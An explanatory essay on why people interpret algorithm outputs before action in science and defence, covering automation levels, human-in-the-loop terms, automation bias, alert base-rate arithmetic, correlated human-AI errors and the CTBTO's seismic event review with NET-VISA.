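# Why a person usually interprets an algorithm's output in science and defence

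## What it means for a person to interpret an algorithm's output

Scientists and armed forces rely on software to search through more data than people could examine by hand, such as seismic records, telescope images, drone footage and intercepted calls. The software usually produces a candidate, an alert, a score or a recommendation, and a person then works out what it means before anyone publishes a finding or fires a weapon. For example, if a detector on a seismic network displays "possible event, 92%", an analyst can look at the recordings, decide that the shaking came from a quarry and delete the entry before it has any effect. If the same detector were connected to a system that stops trains whenever the figure passes 90, it would do the same analysis and be just as likely to be wrong, but an error would stop trains before anyone had looked at it.

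The interpreter of an output is the person who decides what it means and whether it is good enough to publish or act on. When software reports an "event" with a figure of 92%, the interpreter has to work out what both the figure and the word mean. The figure may mean that about 92 of every hundred such reports prove to be real events, or it may be a score on the software's own scale with no such guarantee, and the display looks the same either way. The word "event" could cover an earthquake, an explosion, a passing lorry or a faulty sensor. An output good enough for a provisional list of tremors may be nowhere near good enough for accusing a government of a secret nuclear test.

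### Which parts of the work machines do

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided the work that people share with machines into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. Sheridan and William Verplank had earlier ranked automation on a single scale of ten levels, along which more control for the machine meant less for the person. Splitting the work into stages allows a finer description, because designers can automate each stage to a different degree. In earthquake monitoring and in military targeting the stages look roughly like this:

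| Stage | Earthquake monitoring | Military targeting |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Sensors record ground motion | Drones and satellites collect imagery |
| Analysing it | Software picks out the arrival of seismic waves and estimates where they started | Software detects vehicles or buildings in the imagery |
| Choosing an action | An analyst decides whether the event belongs in the reviewed catalogue | A commander decides whether to strike, and with what |
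| Acting | The agency publishes the catalogue | A crew fires the weapon |

In both science and defence, machines gather most of the data and do a growing share of the analysis, but people still make most of the decisions. Software that analyses data and gives a person information or recommendations, without carrying out the decision, is called a decision-support system. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) point out in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* that armed forces have had such systems for decades. The older ones apply fixed rules, such as a formula for an aircraft's range based on its fuel and speed. Newer ones learn statistical patterns from large datasets, and the review sorts them by whether they describe a situation, predict how it will develop, or prescribe what to do about it.

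Description and prediction fall under gathering and analysing. Prescription is also part of choosing, since a system that recommends a weapon for a target has already done some of the commander's selecting. Automation can therefore extend beyond analysis, although most of the work is analysis. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite an estimate that intelligence personnel perform 85 to 90 percent of targeting, which suggests that most of what a military could automate happens well before anyone decides to strike. They also caution that the word "support" presumes the software strengthens a person's judgement, when the software sometimes weakens it.

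Automating the analysis changes the work left to the person, as Parasuraman and colleagues had noted of automation in general. A seismologist who once read every trace now judges a list of candidates, and she sees the traces the software passed over only if she looks for them.

### In, on and out of the loop

Military officers often follow the US Air Force colonel John Boyd in describing the path from information to action as a loop. Boyd broke decision-making into a repeating cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, which corresponds closely to the four stages of automation. People widely use a set of phrases to describe where the person is in such a loop.

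If the operator of the detector that can stop trains must press a key before the trains stop, the operator is in the loop, meaning that nothing follows from the system's output until a person approves it. If the trains stop unless the operator cancels within a few seconds, the operator is on the loop, meaning that the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. If nobody is in a position to approve or cancel, people are out of the loop. Much of the practical difference between being in the loop and on the loop is what happens when the person does nothing. If the operator is distracted or undecided, the action is held up in the first case but goes ahead in the second.

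Just Security's July 2026 analysis, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, roughly matches "in the loop" to the US Defense Department's term "semi-autonomous weapons", which engage only targets or groups of targets that an operator has selected. "On the loop" is closest to the department's "operator-supervised autonomous weapons". The department defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention once someone has activated it. Horowitz (2025) stresses in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that US policy contains no blanket requirement for a person in the loop.

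All these terms describe how people have set a machine up, rather than what it is technically able to do. The American arms company Anduril makes a drone, the Altius, that can carry out an entire mission alone. The company marketed it as having an operator "on the loop", but its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator must still decide whether the drone attacks a potential target or aborts, which puts the operator "in the loop". A different procedure could make the same drone a different kind of weapon for policy purposes, without any technical improvement.

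### Relying on a system too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated output more than its reliability warrants. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) write in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that, in severe cases, people follow the system even when they have contradictory evidence in front of them. The bias leads to two kinds of error. An error of commission is acting on a wrong output, as when an analyst publishes a quarry blast as an earthquake because the screen showed a score of 92%. An error of omission is missing something because the system did not flag it, as when the analyst never opens the recording of a real tremor because it scored too low to appear on the list.

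Kahn and colleagues give real examples of both errors, from outside science and defence. Their example of commission is a faulty UK Post Office accounting system that used no artificial intelligence. It showed shortfalls at local branches, and 736 sub-postmasters faced wrongful prosecution for embezzlement. Despite substantial evidence that the system was at fault, its users found it easier to believe that hundreds of people were stealing. Their example of omission is the first fatal US crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016. The software failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky, and the driver, who was watching a film, did not brake either. Errors of omission are probably harder to study, since they leave no output to re-examine.

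By this definition, a person shows bias only if they trust the output more than its reliability warrants. If the 92% figure is accurate, an analyst who accepts every such report will be wrong about eight times in a hundred, but may still have trusted the software as much as it deserved. A wrong decision that follows a wrong output is therefore weak evidence of bias on its own. One would also want to know whether the person had reason to doubt the output, or could have found one by looking, and accepted it anyway.

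Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, is the tendency to reject an algorithm's output even when it is likely to be right. After a week of false alarms, an analyst may delete the detection of a real earthquake. One of the three cases in Kahn and colleagues' study, on the US Navy's Aegis combat system, concerns harm from a bias against the automation. Algorithm aversion is easy to overlook because a person who overrules a machine looks diligent. An organisation that worries only about automation bias could count every rejected output as a success for human oversight, even when the output was correct.

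### The argument for having an interpreter

The case for placing a person between an output and its consequences rests on four premises.

1. The system's outputs are uncertain: some will be wrong, and nothing in the output reliably marks which.
2. Some of those errors are costly or irreversible.
3. A person has knowledge bearing on the output that the system lacks.
4. The person will use that knowledge when judging the output.

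If all of these hold, an interpreter will stop some serious errors that would otherwise go through. Whether that justifies the arrangement also depends on how much delay the interpreter adds and how many correct outputs they reject.

Some outputs are much more uncertain than others. A formula for an aircraft's range gives the same answer every time for the same inputs, and a person can check the arithmetic, but they can't check the steps of a model that has learned to recognise vehicles from examples in the same way. The harm an error does also varies. A seismologist can correct a mistaken catalogue entry the next morning and few people will have suffered, but nobody can undo a strike on the wrong building. When errors do little harm and can be reversed, it may be sensible to use the output first and review it afterwards.

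The claim that a person knows things the algorithm doesn't is often true for ordinary reasons. The seismologist knows that the quarry blasts at noon on weekdays. An intelligence officer may have heard that families moved into a former barracks last month, after the newest image in the database was taken. But the claim is not always true. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) describes how F/A-18 jets take off from US aircraft carriers. The flight computer sets the aircraft's attitude during the catapult launch, and the Navy instructs pilots to keep their hands off the control stick because manual correction makes a crash more likely. Under the flight manual, pilots stay "out of the loop" while closely monitoring the sequence, although the stricter term for this role would be closer to "on the loop". Requiring pilots to approve or adjust each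 movement would make the launch more dangerous.

The most doubtful premise is that the person will use what they know. An organisation can require a person to approve every output, but it has much less control over whether that person thinks about any of them. Kahn argues that this is why the phrase "human in the loop" creates a false sense of security. Nadibaidze and colleagues reach a similar view from research on weapons. They find that having a person in or on the loop does not guarantee any particular quality of involvement, and that the person may approve outputs without examining them.

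Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, describe how this could happen without anyone deciding on it. At first the system is an analytic tool and the operator plainly makes the decisions. As the system does more of the filtering and ranking, the operator chooses from a short list drawn up by the software, and the pace of operations leaves less time to ask what is missing from it. Because the system performs well, the operator has fewer occasions to doubt it and gets out of the habit. The operator keeps full formal authority throughout. Annett and Giordano present no measurements, so their reasoning shows how the premise might fail but not how often it does. The Pentagon's planners evidently take the possibility seriously. They revised the US doctrine on choosing targets in April 2026, and the new text cautions against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight, according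 to a Bloomberg report published by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

The argument also depends on a person having time to think, so an interpreter is usual in science and defence but not universal. The trigger of a particle collider, the electronics and software that select which collisions to record, must make each choice in a fraction of a second, and close-in missile defence may have only seconds to stop an incoming weapon. In such cases people interpret beforehand, when they set the rules, and afterwards, when they study the results. More of warfare may move this way. As quoted by NDTV, the revised doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop", with a person initiating actions, and describes later systems in which AI would initiate them and people would monitor.

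### Interpreting and approving

So far "the person" has stood for someone who does two separable tasks. They interpret an output by deciding what it means, and approve it by deciding whether anyone may act on it. The analyst at the seismic network does both in one sitting when she decides that the signal is an earthquake and releases it to the catalogue. Larger organisations tend to split the tasks between people. An image analyst decides that the shape in a drone video is a missile launcher, and a commander, who may have seen only a one-line summary of the video, decides whether the law and the plan of the operation permit an attack.

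Interpreting an output and approving a decision call for different knowledge. A commander can correctly weigh the military value of a launcher against the danger to people nearby, but the attack will still be a disaster if the object is a water tank. Approval catches errors about what is permitted or wise, but it catches errors of identification only if the person approving has the evidence and the time to re-examine what the object is. So when an official states that a human approved a decision, it is still possible that no human interpreted the output it was based on.

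Some rules require a person to interpret an algorithm's output as well as approve it. New Pentagon guidance on software took effect on 8 September 2026. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that the guidance classes AI-written code as unverified input and requires both human review and human approval for any AI-generated change to security- or safety-critical functions. A reviewer has to read the code and work out what it does, so a signature alone would not meet the requirement.

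A sound interpretation can go out of date between the approval and the action. In a hypothetical case from Just Security, aerial reconnaissance detects a formation of enemy tanks, and a commander approves a drone swarm attack on it. The brigade launches the swarm twenty minutes after the detection, and the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the drones arrive. US policy lets an operator select either a single target or a specific group, so the original approval was probably valid. It is unclear whether the policy also allows the drones to search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the group, and no person has looked at any of those tanks since the formation broke up.

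## What a human check adds, and when it adds nothing

A detector that is right about almost every image can still produce mostly false alerts if its target is rare. Searches in science and defence often have this problem because the software goes through an enormous amount of data to find a few signals or missile launchers. A person who checks every alert can make the ones that pass far more trustworthy, but most of that improvement disappears if the person checks only half the alerts.

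### Why most alerts about rare things are false

Three numbers determine how many alerts are correct. The base rate is how common the thing sought is among all the cases examined. The sensitivity is the share of real cases that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of all other cases that it flags by mistake. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, combines them into the positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of a system's alerts that are correct:

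$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{base rate}}{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{base rate} + \text{false-positive rate} \times (1 - \text{base rate})}$$

Suppose a detector searches 1,000,000 images, 100 of which show a real target, with a sensitivity of 99% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It flags 99 of the 100 targets, but also about 1,000 of the other 999,900 images. Only 99 of its 1,099 alerts, or 9%, are correct. The manufacturer could truthfully claim that the detector classifies 99.9% of images correctly, but an analyst who believed every alert on that basis would be wrong ten times out of eleven. If 10,000 of the images showed targets, 91% of the same detector's alerts would be correct.

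Suppose a reviewer examines each alert and approves 95% of the true ones and 5% of the false ones. The share of correct alerts rises to about 65%. If the reviewer approves half of the alerts unread, perhaps because time is short or the system has seemed reliable, the share falls to about 16%.

| | True alerts passed on | False alerts passed on | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
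| Reviewer examines every alert | 94 | 50 | 65% |
| Reviewer approves half unread | 97 | 525 | 16% |

Reading only half the alerts gives much less than half the benefit, because the benefit depends on how much more likely the reviewer is to pass a true alert than a false one. The careful reviewer passes 95% of true alerts and 5% of false ones, a ratio of 19. Multiplying the detector's odds of 99 to 1,000 by 19 gives odds of almost 2 to 1, which is the 65% in the table. A reviewer who approves half the alerts unread and checks the rest carefully passes 97.5% of the true ones and 52.5% of the false ones, a ratio of only 1.9.

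Careful checking is slow. At 20 seconds an alert, one person can check all 1,099 in about 6 hours. At 5 minutes an alert, which might allow the reviewer to find an older image of the same place and compare the two, the work takes about 92 hours, so finishing within an eight-hour day would take about a dozen reviewers. A reviewer who spends only 20 seconds on each image may not achieve the 95% and 5% assumed above.

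The reviewer cannot catch the one target that the detector missed, because it is among the 998,901 images that nobody sees. Looking at each of those for 20 seconds would take about 5,500 hours, and a random sample of 10,000 would have only a 1% chance of including it. The reviewer also wrongly rejects about five of the 99 targets that the detector found, which leaves about 94 of the original 100. Checking alerts therefore reduces false alarms but increases misses. That is a good trade if acting on a false alarm means bombing a house, but it may be a bad one if a miss means failing to warn a city about an incoming missile.

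### When the person and the system make the same mistakes

The 65% figure assumes that the reviewer's errors are independent of the detector's, so that the reviewer is no more likely to see a target in an image without one when the detector has raised a false alert. This is often unrealistic, because the 1,000 false alerts are the images, out of nearly a million, that look most like a target. A water tank shaped like a missile launcher may fool a person too. If the reviewer passes 40% of these lookalikes instead of 5%, about 400 false alerts get through and only 19% of the surviving alerts are correct. An organisation that had tested its reviewer on ordinary images would still expect 65%.

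How much a second reviewer adds also depends on whether they make the same mistakes as the first. If the second is as good as the first and makes independent errors, 97% of the alerts that both accept are correct. If the second also accepts the 50 false alerts that the first accepted, the figure stays near 65% despite the cost of another person.

Software engineers once hoped to improve reliability by having separate teams write the same program, assuming the versions would fail on different inputs. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) describes a 1986 experiment in which the computer scientists Knight and Leveson ran 27 such versions through a million tests each. The versions failed together substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some inputs are harder than others, so even programs with different designs may fail on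 the same ones. Similarly, in breast screening, lesions that are difficult for radiologists are also difficult for AI.

Amoei and colleagues propose that hospitals measure this overlap before they use a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, as a second opinion. In their invented example, clinicians and a model separately diagnose the same 1,000 cases. The clinicians get 95 wrong and the model gets 75 wrong. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong in about seven cases, but the hospital finds fifteen. The model is still right in 80 of the 95 cases that the clinicians got wrong, so it can still be useful as a second opinion, but the hospital should expect more shared errors than it would calculate from the separate error rates.

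*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) measured how much human and model errors overlap on 3,957 questions related to overseeing AI systems, such as whether an AI agent's plan is unsafe. Groups of three people, working unassisted and answering by most common choice, got 62.5% right, and Anthropic's model Sonnet got 65.3%. The correlation between human and model errors was 0.41, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Between Sonnet and Google's Gemini it was 0.60, so a person was a more independent check than another model. The groups were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of the questions, so someone who always knew whose answer to take would have scored 78%.

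Much of this advantage disappeared once people saw the model's suggestions. In one condition, raters chose an answer after seeing up to three candidates from Sonnet, each with a short rationale. Their accuracy on the questions Sonnet got wrong was 20.6%, compared with 36.7% for unassisted groups. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, because they did better on the questions Sonnet got right. An organisation that tracked only overall accuracy would have missed that its reviewers were catching fewer errors. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparison does not establish that the assistance caused the drop, though we would expect such a drop if people were adopting the model's mistakes along with its correct answers.

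An interpreter who has already formed an opinion has to decide how far an algorithm's output should change it. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, analyse this for a person who does not know how good the algorithm is. In their basic model, the person's estimate and the algorithm's each consist of the truth plus some error. If the errors are unrelated or tend to go in opposite directions, and the algorithm's estimate has at least some minimum connection with the truth, the person can be sure of improving by giving it a small weight. If the errors tend to go in the same direction, a gain is guaranteed only when

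$$\gamma < \delta \times \frac{\text{Var}(\phi_H \mid \theta)}{\text{Var}(\phi_H)}$$

Covariance measures how far two quantities vary together. Here γ is the largest covariance the two errors might have, and δ is the smallest covariance the algorithm's estimate might have with the truth. The fraction is the share of the variation in the person's estimates that comes from error. This fraction is small for a skilled analyst, so a little overlap between the two errors is enough to make the algorithm's output unsafe to add.

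Byun and Wilder compared human forecasts with those of OpenAI's GPT-5 models. On a set of questions about future events, human and model errors had a correlation of 0.96, and combining the forecasts was no more accurate than the best use of the human forecasts alone. On predictions about 43 social science experiments, the correlation was 0.22, and combining the forecasts reduced the squared error by about 3%. Part of the 0.96 correlation is probably unavoidable, because when an event that all forecasters thought unlikely happens, they all err in the same direction.

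There may be a level of overlap beyond which combining two opinions cannot help. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) derive such a limit in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* for any rule that combines two answers using stated confidence. Above the limit, the two disagree mainly on cases where both are close to guessing, so their confidence gives little reason to prefer either answer. Their example is a pair of radiologists who trained at the same institution and learned the same rules of thumb. The simple formula for the limit holds only for judges barely better than chance, so its numbers should not be applied to an accurate detector. The result also does not cover discussions that lead to an answer neither person had at the start.

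### What the person may know that the system does not

A reviewer who looks at the same pixels as the detector, and knows nothing else about the place, has limited ability to correct its mistakes. The check is more likely to help when the reviewer has other information. Just Security's *The Machine Got it Wrong?* gives several military examples. A rule that marks any object approaching at more than 300 knots as a potential threat will also mark airliners, so the operator needs to know that civilian aircraft use the airspace. Software may treat digging beside a road at night as a sign that someone is planting a bomb, but in some countries road crews work at night because it is cooler. In Gaza, according to reporting that Just Security cites, regularly changing phone numbers can count towards a person being classified as a combatant, but civilians there often change numbers because they have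 lost their phones or their service in the fighting.

In each example, the person knows something about how common innocent explanations are in that place, which gives them a better base rate for Bayes' rule than the system has. They can use it only if they know what the system assumed. An operator who sees a red marker but has never learned that it means "faster than 300 knots and coming this way" has no particular reason to think of airliners.

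A person still needs this knowledge when the system gives a confidence score. A system is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the outputs given 80% confidence are right. A system that is well calibrated on one set of data may not be on another. Suppose developers tested the image detector on a set in which half the images showed a target, and 99.9% of the images with a score of 99.9% did show one. In the search of a million images, where one in 10,000 shows a target, the same score would correspond to a probability of about 9%, even if the targets and the background looked exactly as they did in the test.

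The change in the base rate is one kind of distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was built on and the data it now receives. *Help Wanted*, an article from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes other ways the data can be unsuitable. The world may change after the training data is collected, an adversary may deliberately corrupt the data, or the data may contain too few examples of unusual but dangerous situations. In one of the article's examples, an algorithm trained on images of Russian tanks identifies enemy tanks very accurately, but a member of the US coalition is using Russian tanks. The algorithm could recognise every tank correctly and still direct fire at an ally. An officer who knows which tanks the allies use can see the problem without understanding the software.

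However, people may not reliably notice such shifts in general. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on the oversight of AI, cites an experiment that tested people and AI together on examples unlike the AI's training data. On three challenging tasks, the teams did not outperform the AI alone. Knowing a specific fact about allied tanks is probably more useful than a general instruction to watch for unfamiliar data.

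A person can also ask how old the information is. If families now live in a former barracks, the reviewer needs the image's date to suspect that it is outdated, and a more recent source to confirm the change.

A calibrated score helps the reviewer decide which alerts to doubt only if it also separates right outputs from wrong ones. If the detector put "9%" beside every one of its 1,099 alerts, it would be perfectly calibrated, but the reviewer couldn't tell which to check first. In Shi and colleagues' study, Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for a correct answer than for a wrong one about 73% of the time, and Gemini's was higher 68% of the time, where chance would give 50%. They also tested 260 set-ups that used confidence scores to choose between the human and the AI answer. Even with the best rule for each set-up, the result was on average 0.3 percentage points worse than always using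 whichever source was more accurate.

### Prediction and judgement

Someone who knows that an alert has a 65% chance of being correct still has to decide what to do about it. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, distinguish prediction from judgement. Prediction means using available information to fill in missing information, such as whether a shape in an image is a launcher. Judgement means deciding how good or bad the possible outcomes would be. They argue that cheaper machine prediction makes human judgement more valuable, since someone must decide whether each new prediction is worth acting on.

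If acting correctly brings a benefit B and acting wrongly does harm C, then acting is worthwhile only when the probability of being right exceeds C/(B + C). Suppose that a commander considers a mistaken strike 19 times as bad as a correct strike is good. The probability must then exceed 95%, so an alert that the reviewer has raised to 65% does not justify a strike. The threshold for sending a drone to take a second look is only about 5% if a wasted flight does a twentieth as much harm as finding a target does good. The detector's raw alerts, at 9%, already justify that flight without a reviewer. A real commander must also obey the law of armed conflict, which cannot be reduced to a ratio.

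People can sometimes exercise judgement in advance. Goldfarb and Lindsay point out that if someone can specify exactly which action should follow from which prediction, a machine can apply that decision many times over. Some medical diagnoses lead to a clear treatment plan in this way. Others, such as diabetes and depression, call for treatment that depends on the patient, so a doctor has to make a new judgement each time. They combine the difficulty of the judgement with the supply of data to suggest where people are needed:

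| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement easy to define | Machines have the advantage, as in logistics | Automation is risky, as in targeting errors |
| Judgement difficult | People and machines work together, as in intelligence | People have the advantage, as in strategy and command |

Automation is risky when data are sparse, because a machine with a clear goal but poor information can efficiently pursue that goal against the wrong target. Even plentiful data may stop being relevant when the mission or the surroundings change, and Goldfarb and Lindsay think people are needed to notice this. An intelligent enemy will try to cause such changes, since it has a reason to switch tactics once software becomes good at detecting the current one.

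This argument rests on economics, not on measurements of how well officers judge. Goldfarb and Lindsay acknowledge in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022) that AI depends on good data and clear judgement, which may be missing in war. Prediction and judgement are also hard to separate fully in practice, because an operator who accepts a recommended strike also accepts how the designers built the software to weigh consequences.

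A human check may also make someone answerable for the decision. Armed forces acknowledge that a machine cannot be legally responsible under the laws of war, so people have to be. But Just Security argues that an operator cannot be fully to blame for an error caused by assumptions they could not have known about. The designers may have legal protection, and the leaders who chose to use the system are unlikely to face a court martial. Goldfarb and Lindsay likewise worry that spreading judgement across an organisation could leave nobody personally responsible. Approving a decision makes someone meaningfully answerable for it only if they could have found the error.

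### Experiments on people and AI working together

People often defend human checks by claiming that a person and a machine together will do better than either alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested this claim by combining the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, which is close to having a human in the loop.

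On average, the combination did worse than the better of its two members. The difference was −0.23 on a scale called Hedges' g, which measures the gap between two averages in standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07. The combinations did beat people working alone, by 0.64. So the AI usually helped the people, but whenever the AI was the stronger member, adding a person tended to make the result worse than leaving the AI alone:

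| Comparison with the better member alone | Average difference (Hedges' g) |
|---|---|
| All experiments | −0.23 |
| People alone were better than AI alone | +0.46 |
| AI alone was better than people alone | −0.54 |
| Tasks of choosing between set options | −0.27 |
| Tasks of creating content | +0.19, not clearly different from zero |

One experiment used the same procedure for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. People classifying images of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which is worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to overrule the AI. If so, a reviewer is most useful when they are better at the task than the system, and may make results worse when the system is better.

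These averages count against the general claim, but they do not show that human checks in science and defence are worthless. The analysis excluded tasks that a person or an AI cannot do alone, such as searching a million images, which no analyst could do by hand. Accuracy also weights a miss and a false alarm equally, whereas an armed force may accept several extra misses to avoid one mistaken strike. The results varied greatly between experiments, and *Confirmation bias* reports that the studies from 2022 and 2023 taken alone showed no overall effect in either direction.

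The experiments may also have given people too little chance to learn. Explaining the AI's output or displaying its confidence made no significant difference overall in the 2024 analysis. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined all 74 papers in that analysis and found that most had overlooked ways of helping participants learn, such as telling them whether their answers were right. People working with AI tended to outperform the better of the two alone when they received both this feedback and explanations, but tended to do worse when they received explanations without feedback. The evidence is tentative, but it raises particular concern about military reviewers, who may never find out whether a target they approved was real.

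More capable AI does not seem to have removed the problem. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers. People working with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and again did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.35. Only 54 experiments measured the AI alone, and excluding outliers among them reduced the shortfall to 0.20. AI agents also did most of the searching and data extraction, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage.

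Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of a task. The 2024 analysis had found only three experiments that assigned separate parts in advance, too few to settle the question. The newer finding is exploratory, and experiments that divide the work may differ from the rest in other ways. It is consistent with the calculation for the million images, in which a reviewer who has a recent photograph or a list of allied vehicles is more likely to correct the detector than one who searches for the same shapes again.

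## How scientific instruments and databases pass results to people

For more than twenty years, the International Data Centre in Vienna has kept both the list of earthquakes and explosions that its software proposes and the list that its analysts approve. Comparing the two shows that the analysts throw out roughly half of the events the software proposes and find more than a quarter of the final list themselves. People do less in gravitational-wave alerts, where they withdraw notices that the software has already sent, and the makers of one large planet catalogue stopped vetting individual signals.

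### Nuclear-test monitoring

The Data Centre is part of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), which watches for nuclear explosions under a 1996 treaty. The treaty is not in force because nine countries that must ratify it have not done so, but the monitoring system already operates. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) counts 293 certified stations at the end of 2025, out of a planned 321. Most record vibrations in the ground, ocean or air, and the rest sample the air for radioactive particles and gases.

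The software looks for events by first analysing the vibrations recorded at each station separately. It marks a detection when the signal over the last few moments is much stronger than the longer-term average, and it estimates what type of wave arrived and from which direction. A program called Global Association (GA) then looks for places and times that could explain detections at several stations at once. It issues three lists of events as more data come in, and analysts work from the last one.

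| List | Available | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Event List 1 (SEL1) | After 1 hour | Automatic events from the main seismic stations and the ocean stations |
| Standard Event List 2 (SEL2) | After 4 hours | A new version with auxiliary seismic stations and infrasound (very low-frequency sound in the air) |
| Standard Event List 3 (SEL3) | After 6 hours | The final automatic list |
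| Late Event Bulletin (LEB) | After human review | Events that analysts accept, from at least three seismic, two infrasound or two ocean stations |
| Reviewed Event Bulletin (REB) | After human review | The part of the LEB that meets stricter criteria, including at least three primary stations |

An analyst sees the recordings with the software's proposed wave arrivals marked on them. They can move an arrival the software timed badly, add one it missed, or separate two earthquakes it merged into one. They delete events whose arrivals are inconsistent with each other and recalculate the locations of the events they keep. The bulletin then goes through other checks for quality and consistency.

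The share of automatic events that analysts reject depends on which lists one compares. In *Expert-Guided Class-Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Scores for Interpretable Classification with Informative Missingness*, Cohen, Steinberg and colleagues (2026) compared 587,407 SEL1 events from a ten-year period with the LEB and found no match for more than 58% of them. SEL3 draws on more data, but 56% of its events between July 2018 and July 2019 had no counterpart in the REB, although some of those were real events too small to meet the REB's criteria.

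One reason so many automatic events are false is that GA considers only the stations that detected something. If a station in Bolivia and another in Kazakhstan each pick up an unrelated tremor at the right moments, GA can combine them into an earthquake that never happened. If three closer stations recorded nothing, an analyst who knows which stations should have detected an event of that size in that place will notice.

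Some of this knowledge can go into software. Cohen and colleagues modelled each station's chance of detecting a given event, then scored every automatic event by how well the model fitted which stations had detected it and which had not. They set several classifiers to keep 95% of the real events. Adding the scores to a simple classifier raised the share of false events it rejected from 30% to 59%. A more complex classifier, which also used the raw pattern of detections at each station, rejected 72%. They kept an event's location out of the final scoring because a rule that rejected events more readily in some places than others would show a cheating government where to test.

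Even the best of these classifiers would discard one real event in twenty, or about 12,000 events over the ten years of data. Cohen and colleagues therefore present the method as a way to reduce the analysts' workload rather than replace them.

The analysts also look for events missing from the list. *Analysis and Insights on Manually Added Events by IDC Analysts* (Wang, Bittner and colleagues, 2023) reports that analysts added 167,966 events between January 2010 and November 2022, or about 36 a day. These events, most of them small, made up 27% of the LEB, or 36% by a different method of matching the lists. In 2013, SEL3 contained 54,327 events and the LEB 42,782. If analysts added 27% of the LEB that year, about 31,000 automatic events survived, or roughly 57% of those in SEL3.

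One of the added events was a magnitude 4.4 tremor off the coast of Chile, which is not especially small. Eight seismic stations detected it, and it appeared in SEL1 but not in SEL2 or SEL3. The software had given the wrong wave type to nearly every arrival, so the detections no longer seemed to come from the same event. The software often made this error at some stations. At the Bolivian station LPAZ, it labelled 130 arrivals from that area as Pn waves, while analysts labelled 1,913 that way. A reviewer who only checked the entries in SEL3 would have missed the event. The Data Centre's analysts can recover some missed events because they have the original recordings and time to search them, unlike the reviewer of a million images in the earlier calculation.

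Analysts do not find all the real events that the software misses. *Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* (2017) compared several lists of seismic events with the records of much denser networks in the western United States. About half the events in SEL3, an automatic list, were real. Nearly all the events in the human-reviewed LEB were real, but it contained only 9% of the events that the denser networks had recorded. The comparison is harsh, because most of those events were tiny and the CTBTO's stations are far apart. Still, it suggests that analysts are much better at removing false events than at finding faint real ones.

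### What NET-VISA changed

The CTBTO has since given its analysts a program, NET-VISA, that helps mainly with the faint events. It came out of a 2009 project with machine-learning researchers. NET-VISA compares the possibility that an event caused a set of detections with the possibility that they are noise or the trailing echoes of something else. Like the analysts, it accounts for how likely each station was to detect the event. It learns most of its probabilities from the last 60 days of the LEB, updating them weekly, so the analysts who use the program also supply its training examples.

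Since January 2018, after reviewing SEL3, analysts have pressed a button to see the events that only NET-VISA proposes. In an early trial, two analysts rechecked three days of data for which the bulletin was already complete. NET-VISA proposed 116 further events. The analysts rejected nearly two thirds of them but accepted 42 as real events that people had missed. Six of the 42 met the criteria for the REB.

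NET-VISA brought a similar kind of gain in regular use. From July 2018 to July 2019, its automatic list contained 86% of the events in the REB, compared with 70% for SEL3, so it missed about half as many. Of the events it listed, 53% had no counterpart in the REB, only slightly better than the 56% for SEL3. This reflects a choice the developers made when deciding how much past data the program should learn from. They counted a missed event as ten times as bad as a false alarm, and could do this because an analyst would delete the false alarms.

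A program that learns from the analysts' own list could in principle learn to miss the same events they do. A test on data from 2013 is reassuring. It used events that other seismologists had located to within 5 kilometres without relying on the CTBTO's bulletins. NET-VISA found 93 of these events that were in neither the automatic list (SEL3) nor the analysts' list (LEB), while the LEB included 8 that both NET-VISA and SEL3 missed.

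Another worry was that NET-VISA gives an event a lower score if earthquakes are rare at its location, and a secret test may happen in such a place. North Korea's 2013 nuclear test was in the same data. Its unusual location lowered its score by 12.7 points, but the total was still 821.5 because so many stations had recorded a clear signal. A very small explosion would produce much less evidence to offset the penalty.

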